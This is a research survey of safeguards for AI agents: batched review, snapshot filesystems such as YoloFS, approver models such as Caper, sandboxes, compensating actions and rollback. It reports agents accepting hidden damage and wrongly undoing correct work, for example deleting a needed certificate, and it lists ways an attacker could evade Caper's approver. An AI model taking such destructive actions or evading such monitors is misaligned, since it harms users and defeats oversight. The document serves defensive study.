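Reviewers may be especially likely to miss security errors in large changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of nine factors that distinguished the two groups, the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor. As that number rose, reviewers became less likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 0.76). Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch it.

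Practitioners also advise keeping batches small. Under Google's engineering guide, 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). The paper also cites two earlier studies that found reviews more effective on smaller changes, but notes that there is very little numerical guidance on size.

#### Checking partway through

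A user can also review a long task in a few stages. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could ruin everything after it. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the work alone. The researchers then built a model to schedule the checks and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the scheduled checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks.

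A simplified calculation shows why the best interval lies in between. Let *p* be the chance that a step goes wrong, *s* the time a step takes, and *c* the fixed cost of interrupting the user. If the user checks after every *k* steps, the interruptions cost *c*/*k* per step. An error wastes about *k*/2 steps before the next check, which adds *p* × *s* × *k*/2. The total is lowest at

*k* = √(2*c* / *ps*).

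If an interruption takes 30 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds and one step in 20 goes wrong, the user should check about every 8 steps. If only one in 100 goes wrong, the user should check about every 17. More reliable agents can therefore work in larger batches, but the best batch size grows only with the square root of the improvement in reliability. The formula applies only if each check finds every error. If people miss more errors in longer batches, as the code-review studies suggest, the best interval is shorter.

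Zhou and colleagues aimed to avoid wasted work, and they measured time and preference. Their result doesn't show that people catch more harmful actions when they check in stages.

#### What nobody has measured for agents

No published experiment appears to have compared approving each step with reviewing a staged batch on the same agent task, or measured how error detection falls as the batch grows. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) covers pull requests from both agents and people, but notes that the earlier review studies it builds on covered only changes made by people.

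Agents' work may be harder to review than a colleague's code, partly because an agent can fill an outbox faster than any colleague could. A programmer can also ask a colleague why a line of code is there and put some trust in the answer, but a hijacked agent would give the explanation that suits the attacker. On the other hand, an e-mail is easier to read than code, and a user can judge a reply to a known colleague in a few seconds. The code-review figures could therefore be too high or too low for an office assistant.

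An attacker can also choose where to put the harmful item. GitHub and similar tools list files alphabetically by default, so a hijacked coding agent could give the dangerous file a name that places it last. The harness should put the riskiest items first. It can also split the batch into parts small enough to read in one sitting, and release each part only after the user has opened every item in it. This prevents a single click from releasing forty messages unseen, though it doesn't prove that the user read them.

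## Snapshots and sandboxes for files and programs

A user who commits a staged batch and finds a mistake a day later can still recover if the system kept the earlier files. Keeping them takes little storage, and the user can restore them without anyone else's help, so file changes are among the easiest agent actions to make reversible. Restoring files can't undo a password leak, though, so these designs also need a sandbox to limit which files the agent's programs can read and which networks they can reach.

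### How copy-on-write works

Suppose a folder holds a 2 MB budget sheet, 1 MB of meeting notes and a 500 MB photo archive. Copying the folder before each of the agent's commands would take 503 MB every time. A copy-on-write system keeps a list linking each file name to its stored contents, and a snapshot saves only this list. When the agent edits the budget sheet, the system writes the new version elsewhere on the disk and leaves the old one in place. When the agent deletes the notes, the system removes their name from the current list but keeps the contents, because the snapshot still refers to them.

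| File | Snapshot at 9:00 | Current list at 9:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget sheet | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Meeting notes | Version 1 | No file |
| Photo archive | Version 1 | Version 1 |

The snapshot takes up about 3 MB, the combined size of the old budget sheet and the notes. To roll back, the system only has to return to the 9:00 list.

The snapshot and the current folder share a single copy of the photo archive, so a snapshot is not a backup, and a command that wipes the disk destroys both.

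### Why Git is not enough

Coding agents often work in projects that already use Git, which also keeps old versions. But Git saves a version only when someone commits, and it covers only files inside the project. In 42% of the harmful cases Zhong and colleagues studied, the damage reached files outside the project. Git also skips any file the user has told it to ignore, and Zhong and colleagues point out that these files are often large or sensitive, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. As earlier chapters showed, Git misses some changes to file permissions, and the agent can delete the history.

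Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, have built-in copy-on-write snapshots. A snapshot of a whole disk captures everything on it, but restoring it undoes everyone's changes, so rolling back the agent's last command could also discard a letter the user has just written. Users would also have to move their existing files to a disk formatted with one of these filesystems.

OverlayFS, part of Linux, puts the agent's changes in a layer above the untouched originals. It needs another layer for each snapshot, and file look-ups slow down as the layers accumulate. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, it failed at about 50 snapshots. Renaming a file also copies it into the new layer, so renaming the photo archive would copy all 500 MB.

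### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built the YoloFS filesystem to close these gaps. It sits between the agent's programs and the real files, and keeps a list like the one above, in which each name refers to a staged copy, the original on the disk, or nothing. As with a shadow copy, the agent sees its own changes while the real folder stays as it was. Renaming the photo archive changes only the list.

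1. *Stage.* YoloFS holds back every write, deletion and rename, whichever program makes it, and logs the change in a journal.
2. *Snapshot.* After each command, it adds a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If a later command changes a staged file again, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the earlier one.
3. *Return.* The agent can go back to any marker. YoloFS rebuilds the list from the journal without deleting anything, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake. The user can also see what the agent abandoned.
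4. *Ask.* Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS checks access to protected paths in advance. It pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that path. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
5. *Commit.* The user reviews the remaining changes and the refused accesses, then commits the changes, discards them or leaves them staged.

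YoloFS lets only the user commit staged changes, answer a prompt or change a rule. It enforces this in the operating system's kernel, which rejects such requests from any program the agent has started. A hijacked agent can therefore make harmful changes in the staging area but can't commit them.

The prompts are also more informative than a request to approve a command. In the earlier example of `cargo build` with a malicious dependency, the user would see a request to read the SSH key, which a build has no obvious reason to read. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before a program reads their home directory but not before it reads a file in the project. A `.env` file in the project therefore needs its own rule.

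YoloFS runs only on Linux and adds little delay. In a test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes, it was as fast as the ordinary filesystem except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

#### Hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. For example, a tool meant to check code style deleted source files. The damage came from a readable script in three projects, a Makefile or a chain of scripts in five, and a compiled program without source code in three.

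Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in eight tasks and returned to the previous snapshot, although nobody had told it to look for anything suspicious. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the job. In one of these, an installation script overwrote the project's settings, and Claude judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The changes in all three tasks stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them. No users took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have.

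The projects were only 10 to 41 lines long, which made a missing file easy to notice. The agent also acted in the user's interest, since the damage came from the tools it ran. A hijacked agent would have no reason to undo its own damage, so the user would have to rely on the permission prompts and the final review.

#### Routine work

In a second test, Zhong and colleagues counted how often the user had to act during 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

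| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Inside the project, YoloFS needed no user interactions, while plain Claude Code needed 0.8 per task. Outside the project, the gap was much smaller, with 0.9 per task for YoloFS and 1.1 for Claude Code. Codex matched YoloFS inside the project by letting commands write freely there, but it doesn't stage the changes for review.

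The count leaves out YoloFS's final review, which matters for tasks this short. A user who reviewed after every task would act 1.4 times per task, more than with plain Claude Code. Reviewing after every ten tasks would bring the average down to 0.5. YoloFS therefore saves effort only if the user reviews work in batches, and the previous chapter showed that people may miss more errors in larger batches.

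### Caper

Caper, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has a separate model judge each command's effects before the agent continues.

1. *Save.* Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access.
2. *Run.* The command runs once in the container while Caper records the files it uses, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper withholds the output from the agent.
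3. *Report.* Caper reduces the record to a short list of effects, including lasting file changes, attempted connections and reads of credentials. For small text files, it shows what changed. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.
4. *Judge.* A second language model, the approver, decides whether the effects fit the user's task.
5. *Keep or restore.* If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

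Withholding the output lets Caper stop some leaks that a file rollback can't undo. If a command prints a password and the approver blocks it, the agent never sees the password.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on an extended version of the hidden-damage tasks. They took 13 projects from Zhong and colleagues' collection and rewrote the tools so that they deleted or overwrote a protected file, which produced 102 dangerous tasks. Each had a harmless twin that differed only in the tool's code, so an approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart. The agent used the model GLM-5.3-Flash in every run below.

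| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler harness | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

In the remaining runs, the protected file survived but the agent didn't finish the task.

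Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks that includes leaks and weakened security settings. Harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS kept the real files safe in all 11 tasks, while Wu and colleagues report harm in 35.3% of theirs. Most of the difference comes from how the two teams counted harm. Wu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they judged the staged files as the agent left them, before any human review, so their figure includes damage that a user could still reject.

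Counted this way, the original test also had a substantial harm rate, since Claude accepted the damage in 3 of 11 tasks (27%). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 57%, which includes 35.3%. The papers' estimates of how often an agent accepts hidden damage are therefore roughly consistent.

Other differences could have moved the figure in either direction. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash in a later version of Claude Code. Wu and colleagues also recreated the commands and change summaries that YoloFS's agent sees, without the permission prompts, instead of running YoloFS itself. The missing prompts probably mattered little in the 102 tasks, where the damage was to files inside the project. They could matter more on SABER, where harm with the recreated YoloFS was 21.2%, slightly above the 19.7% without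 approval. Wu and colleagues blame leaked credentials, which no rollback can recover, but the real YoloFS would have asked before some of those reads. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

A final review would narrow the gap between the systems. If users rejected about 80% of the damage that YoloFS staged, the remaining harm would be about 7%, the same as with Caper inside Claude Code. This seems achievable when the damage is a missing source file in a tiny project, but harder when it is one changed line among hundreds of files. The review also comes too late to help the agent finish its work, so someone still has to complete the task even if the user rejects all the damage.

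The two designs would work well together. An approver could check each command, and the user could review the changes made by the approved commands before they reached the real files. Neither paper tested this combination.

### What the approver needs to see

To find out why Caper worked, Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different information about the 102 pairs of tasks.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
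|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the scripts it called. These predictions prevented as much harm as running the command first, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every one that used a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. Running the command first therefore mainly helps the approver confidently allow harmless commands.

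Surprisingly, the approver did best without the conversation. The difference in harm is only 1 task against 8, and each version ran once, so the result may not repeat. The tasks also suited an approver without context, because the user never wanted the protected file deleted or overwritten. If a user does ask the agent to delete a folder, an approver given only the command and its effects has no evidence that the user wanted the deletion.

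The approver also needs to see what changed in a file. When Wu and colleagues removed those details from the report, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, because a file replaced with a stub appeared only as a change in size. Even full details don't help much if the approver misjudges them. A weaker model with the full report blocked only 4.9% of the harmless twins, but 33.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

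Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. The snapshot and tracing added about half a second when the approver allowed a command and 1.5 seconds when it blocked one. Over a hundred commands, the delay would total about six minutes, though a user would hardly notice it during an overnight job. Model costs roughly tripled on SABER, from $0.006 to $0.019 per task.

### How sandboxes reduce prompts

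Caper's container is an unusually strict sandbox because it has no network access. A looser sandbox can still replace many prompts, since users don't need to approve a command that can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in the company's internal use.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and its staff may work on projects that suit a sandbox better than most. The figure is also only a measure of the number of prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented or how carefully people read the remaining prompts.

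Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to let commands change files only in the current project folder. A proxy outside the sandbox handles all network traffic, limiting connections to approved sites and asking the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that both limits are needed, because an agent with open network access could leak the user's SSH keys, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

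The web version of Claude Code also keeps the user's real Git credentials outside the sandbox, so even a fully hijacked agent can't reveal them. When the agent uploads code, a proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch before adding the credentials.

A sandbox around the shell doesn't cover everything an agent does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a container. A harness that stops asking for approval of sandboxed commands should therefore keep its other checks for tools that run outside the sandbox.

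When Codex runs on a user's own machine, its sandbox has network access turned off by default. OpenAI's staff use a looser policy, which allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandbox that is too strict brings back approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites and builds, after which the harness offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off. In the hidden-damage test, Codex hit a sandbox restriction and asked to run the command outside the sandbox, but its prompt didn't show the damage.

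A sandbox that lets an agent do its work still leaves the project's files exposed to damage. An agent that can edit a budget spreadsheet can also ruin it without leaving the permitted folder, so the sandbox needs snapshots as well.

### Checkpoints in current coding agents

Several coding agents already save snapshots, usually called checkpoints, but what they can restore varies widely.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. Restoring a checkpoint undoes only the changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so it can't bring back a file that the agent deleted with a shell command. It also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task. Anthropic warns that checkpoints don't replace version control. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the list of agent edits in VS Code also omits changes made by terminal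 commands and scripts. Both features therefore miss the changes that are hardest to predict, such as those made by `make clean`.

GitHub warns that rewinding in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, restores the entire workspace. This reverses changes made by shell commands, but it also discards any edits the user has made since the snapshot and deletes any files created since then. Cursor's checkpoints track only the agent's changes, not manual edits.

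Google's Gemini CLI saves the project's files to a separate Git repository in the user's home directory before a file-editing tool runs. The feature is off by default, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. The repository survives if the agent deletes the project folder, but an agent with all the user's privileges could delete the repository too.

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, also has checkpoints off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says this is because most users never roll back and the saved copies take up a lot of storage over time. The storage demand is a real drawback, but rare use is a weak argument against a safeguard that people need only when something goes badly wrong.

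Replit, an online service for building apps, includes databases in its checkpoints. But according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user chooses to include it, and never automatically restores the production database, which real customers use. This is a sensible default, because restoring yesterday's production data would erase today's orders, but rolling back the code therefore doesn't repair customer records that the agent has damaged.

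### Damage that a rollback can't undo

Restoring local files doesn't bring back a record that a command deleted on a remote server. Caper avoids this by blocking the network, but an agent that answers office mail needs a connection. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each outgoing request and returns a placeholder answer, so the approver can judge the request before anything is sent. This works for a file upload but not when the agent needs a real answer, such as a supplier's toner price.

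Allowing a few trusted sites is safer for downloads than for uploads. A rollback removes any package the agent downloaded into the container, but an outgoing request can carry a secret. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outbound access can leak whatever the agent can read. Isolation also doesn't change what the model's provider receives. If Claude Code reads a password file inside a sandbox, the contents still go to Anthropic's servers, so the surest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox.

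Some changes do damage only after the user has committed them. For example, a command can add a line to a startup file or schedule a job for next week. Wu and colleagues tell Caper's approver to look for such changes. In SABER's tasks of this kind, harm fell from 20.4% without approval to 7.4% with Caper, but only to 18.5% with Caper inside Claude Code. This may be because Claude Code can make the change with its file-editing tools, which Caper doesn't check.

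An attacker who knew about Caper could write a program that detects when it is running in a test container and behaves well until it gets out. The attacker could also split a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands, or plant text in a file to mislead the approver. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, and neither of their test sets includes such an attacker.

An honest mistake can also go unnoticed until the saved copies are gone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. If the assistant enters a wrong formula in the budget sheet and nobody notices for six weeks, the checkpoint will be gone. An older backup would still have the right formula, but restoring the whole sheet would erase six weeks of correct entries, so the user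 would have to find and repair the formula by hand.

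## Compensating actions after an effect has been released

A snapshot can restore the budget sheet, but it can't retrieve an e-mail from a colleague's inbox or money from an airline. Once an effect has left the user's systems, the agent can only offset it with another action, such as cancelling a booking or sending a correction. Such a compensating action usually comes close to restoring the original state, but it can fail, cost money or do new damage.

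### Sagas

A database normally treats a group of related changes as one transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or not at all. This works badly for tasks that take hours. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that long transactions can severely slow a busy system or force many other transactions to roll back.

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action that offsets it. If the third step fails after T1 and T2 have run, the system runs their compensating actions in reverse order, C2 and then C1. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and added a paid bag has to cancel the bag while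 the booking still exists.

Suppose the office assistant is arranging a trip. It buys a flight, tells a colleague when the user will arrive, and then finds that the hotel is full.

| Step | Compensating action | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $400 flight | Cancel it for a $60 fee | The user has lost $60 and may wait days for the other $340 |
| E-mail the arrival time to a colleague | Send a correction | The colleague has read both messages and may have moved a meeting |
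| Book the hotel | None, because the booking failed | Nothing |

The saga has worked as designed, but the user has lost $60 and the colleague may have rearranged their week. Undoing the steps in reverse order can also cause trouble, because the assistant sends the correction before it cancels the ticket. If the airline then refuses the cancellation, the colleague believes the trip is off while the user still holds a ticket.

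A better order of steps would have avoided most of this. Let *q* be the chance that a step fails and *k* the cost of offsetting it once it has succeeded. If failures are independent, the expected loss is lowest when the agent takes the steps in increasing order of *k*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Suppose the hotel booking fails 10% of the time and can be cancelled for free, while the flight booking fails 2% of the time. Booking the flight first loses an average of $5.88 per trip (0.98 × 0.10 × $60), while booking the hotel first loses nothing. The e-mail should go last because it almost never fails to send and correcting it always has some cost.

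### Rewinding an e-mail server

A saga undoes everything after the point of failure, including work that was correct. Aaron Brown and David Patterson dealt with this problem in *Undo for Operators* (2003), which describes an e-mail store that the people running it could rewind. A program in front of the mail server logged what users did, such as receiving, reading, moving and deleting messages. Recovery then took three stages:

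1. *Rewind.* The operator returns the whole server to a state from before the mistake.
2. *Repair.* The operator fixes the cause, such as a filter that was throwing away good mail.
3. *Replay.* The system repeats the users' logged actions on the repaired server, so they keep the work they did in the meantime.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the repair removes an infected message, a user who has already read it will find it missing. Brown and Patterson's system detected such differences and compensated by leaving the user a message explaining the change. Such changes are easier to accept in mail, since people already expect messages to arrive late or out of order. An explanation would be a poor remedy for someone who had acted on a wrong bank balance.

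The same three stages would help with the wrong formula in the budget sheet that nobody noticed for six weeks. If the harness had logged each later edit, the user could restore the old sheet, correct the formula and replay those edits. This would not reverse decisions people had already made from the wrong totals.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Sagas and the e-mail store relied on engineers who knew every operation in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write its recovery procedure beforehand. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), which Perera and colleagues presented in May 2026, builds the procedure from a record of what the agent did.

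1. *Log the call.* RAC records each tool call before it runs, with its inputs, and adds the result afterwards.
2. *Try to continue.* If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC retries it. Otherwise, it asks a language model for another tool that would do the job.
3. *Find the counterpart.* If nothing works, RAC goes back through the log and looks for a tool that offsets each completed call. The developer can list these pairs in the agent's settings, or the tool's own MCP description can name its counterpart through a label that Perera and colleagues propose. If neither does, RAC asks a language model.
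4. *Fill in the parameters.* To cancel a flight, RAC needs the confirmation reference that the booking returned. It takes this from the log, following the developer's instructions or asking a language model which earlier value fits.
5. *Run and report.* RAC runs the compensating calls in reverse order and tells the agent what happened. If a compensating call fails, RAC reports the error to the user.

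RAC undoes everything in the log because it has no way to limit a rollback to one part of a task. If a hotel booking fails, RAC could therefore also cancel a toner order that the assistant had placed correctly in the same session.

#### What the tests found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. The first test used τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks.

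| Tasks | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

These scores also count a run as successful if the agent hands the task to a human and leaves no side effects. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM mostly did that and completed only 2% of them, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM on those tasks (176,000 against 100,000), but usually far fewer on five harder planning tasks (for example, 10,000 against 250,000 on one of them).

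Only one task really tested a multi-step rollback. The agent had to book separate flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the right outcome was to cancel the first two. The plain agent failed all three runs, while SagaLLM succeeded in one and RAC in two. When Perera and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. They attributed the drop on this and some other tasks to hallucination.

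Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they give reason to doubt that RAC guarantees a clean rollback. RAC uses ordinary code to keep the log and set the order of compensation, but in most of the tests a language model chose the compensating actions and their parameters. Developers can remove that source of error by listing them by hand, as in GoEx's table of reverse calls.

#### No counterpart, no side effect?

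If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and defend it with the example of printing text to the screen. Printing can't be undone, so a system that raised an error whenever it found no compensating action would constantly interrupt harmless work.

But the most dangerous actions have no counterpart either. If the assistant sends bank statements to a stranger, RAC finds no tool to retrieve them, so it skips the call, as it would skip a printed line. Its report could then describe a complete rollback even though the stranger still has the statements. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats an unknown call as irreversible, makes the opposite error by interrupting too often.

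A harness can avoid both errors by labelling each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible and checking the label before the call runs. RAC looks for most compensating actions only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to stop a call that has none.

Like Atomix, RAC offers little protection against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can pay a thief without causing any error that would start a rollback.

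### Restoring files, memory and remote records together

Local file changes and remote effects are often part of the same task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines rollback as restoring a checkpoint and running compensating actions where they are available. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. Many of the 435 are memory studies or benchmarks that didn't need one, so the share among working products could be quite different.

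#### AgentRewind

When an agent using AgentRewind is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores both the agent's context (the conversation and tool results that the model works from) and the files in its workspace to that checkpoint. It adds the note to the context so the agent doesn't repeat the failed plan.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, in which the agent could submit its work repeatedly and learn the first requirement it had missed. It also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

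| Version, all with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

The last version did worse than no rewinding at all. It returned the agent's memory to the checkpoint but left in the files everything the agent had done since. Rewinding an agent's memory but not a remote database creates the same mismatch.

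These tasks suit rewinding because the agent repeatedly got outside feedback that its work was wrong. Most office work has no such check. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool detected a deviation, but no response removed it. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note might have helped with some of those, but only if the agent had identified the plan as the problem.

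AgentRewind can't undo network requests or anything else outside the workspace. It avoids repeating effects from before the checkpoint, because it restores earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again. External effects from after the checkpoint stay in place, and the restored agent has no record of them unless they are in the note.

#### Planarian

Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reverses remote changes. In the paper's example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

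Planarian pauses the sandbox, saves its files and running programs, and records the current position in the log of remote calls. To roll back, it compensates for every remote call made after that point, in reverse order, and then restores the sandbox. Unlike AgentRewind, it doesn't rewind the agent's context, but gives the harness a notice of the rollback to add to the context. For each database command, it saves the rows that the command will change or delete, runs the command, and records which rows were added or changed, all in one transaction. It can later restore the saved rows and delete the added ones.

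Unlike RAC, Planarian blocks any remote call that it can't compensate for. This is safer, but it would stop an office assistant from sending any e-mail unless the harness passed such calls to an outbox. The prototype can compensate only for database commands. On 50 database tasks, saving the state after every request and then rolling back added about 3% to the total time, so the delay is little reason to leave such a system out.

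Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. In a shared budget database, putting an old value back could therefore erase a colleague's later correction, just as restoring a saved file can.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 at 10:02 and the program crashes a minute later. The harness restores the checkpoint from 10:00, when the invoice was still unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

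Ordinary payment software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets the bank recognize a repeated request and discard it. This works because the software sends the identical request, including the key, when it retries. A language model writes the request again from scratch, often with a new identifier, and the bank then treats the retry as a separate payment.

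In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent is restored to an earlier checkpoint after making a payment. They used Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. All ten runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the ten runs without one did. The researchers deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the results don't show how often such badly timed restores happen. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

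The harness can solve part of the problem by creating the key itself and storing it where a restore won't change it. It must then determine whether the restored agent's request repeats the old payment or makes a new one. A key based on the request's exact text would miss a repeat if the agent reworded the payment reference, while a key based on the recipient and amount would block payment of a second $500 invoice from the same supplier.

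Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log, which records every irreversible call and is kept when the agent is restored. When the restored agent makes such a call, a second language model compares it with the log. The model compares details that show intent, such as the recipient and amount, and ignores those that normally vary, such as timestamps.

- If the call matches an earlier one, the harness returns the recorded result without running it.
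- If it differs, the harness blocks the call and shows the earlier entry. The call can go ahead only as an explicit new branch of the task.
- If it reuses a one-time approval that the agent has already spent, the harness warns the agent before the call.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested this design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived. A simpler way to guard against reuse of one-time approvals is for the service that accepts them to keep a list of those already used. In their experiment, a service with such a list rejected every reuse.

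As with an e-mail sent from the outbox, a crash before the bank replies leaves the outcome uncertain, because the log shows only that the agent tried to pay. Wang and colleagues consider a retry safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if running the action twice does no harm, or if the service discards duplicates. The harness should therefore check with the bank whether the payment went through before it lets the agent try again.

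Planarian avoids duplicates differently, by reversing the remote change as part of the rollback for the calls it supports. Repeating the change is then correct, and the agent's context still shows what it did before. For a payment, this would mean obtaining a refund before the agent pays again. If the supplier refuses a refund, the context has to show that the invoice is already paid.

### When undoing does the damage

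An agent can also take compensating actions that aren't needed. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, a machine broke down permanently and SagaLLM kept making new plans. With no limit on tokens, they report, it ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. These were simulated, but at the $60 cancellation fee from the trip above, they would have cost about $2 million.

An agent can also undo good work because someone tells it to. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests what agents do when a message falsely blames their finished work for a later problem. Its benchmark has 365 tasks. In each scored run, the work is correct before the accusation arrives, and the agent can find records that support the work. The evidence that would settle the matter is on a system the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave the work alone and ask for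 that evidence.

Mao and colleagues measured three main things:

- *Accepted blame* is the share of runs in which the agent at least partly accepted the accusation, as judged by another language model.
- *Damage rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's changes made at least one later event fail. For example, 60 secure connections to a website all succeed while the right certificate is in place and fail once the agent removes it.
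- *Average harm* is the percentage of those events that failed, averaged over all runs.

Among 14 models running in Claude Code, the damage rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Finding the evidence did not always prevent damage. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate after identifying that no replacement existed and that removal would disable secure connections. In 59% of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that supported the work.

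Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence in the workspace before it deleted or reversed verified work. The second had the harness block destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again. The third applied the same block only when the recent conversation looked as though the agent was wrongly accepting blame or ignoring evidence.

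| Safeguard | Accepted blame | Damage rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate on destructive calls | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The gate on destructive calls cut the damage rate by about 72%, and the version triggered by warning signs by about 74%. The written rule, only a few lines of text, did nearly as well, but a hijacked agent could ignore it. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a gate that blocked every reversal would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often these gates would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

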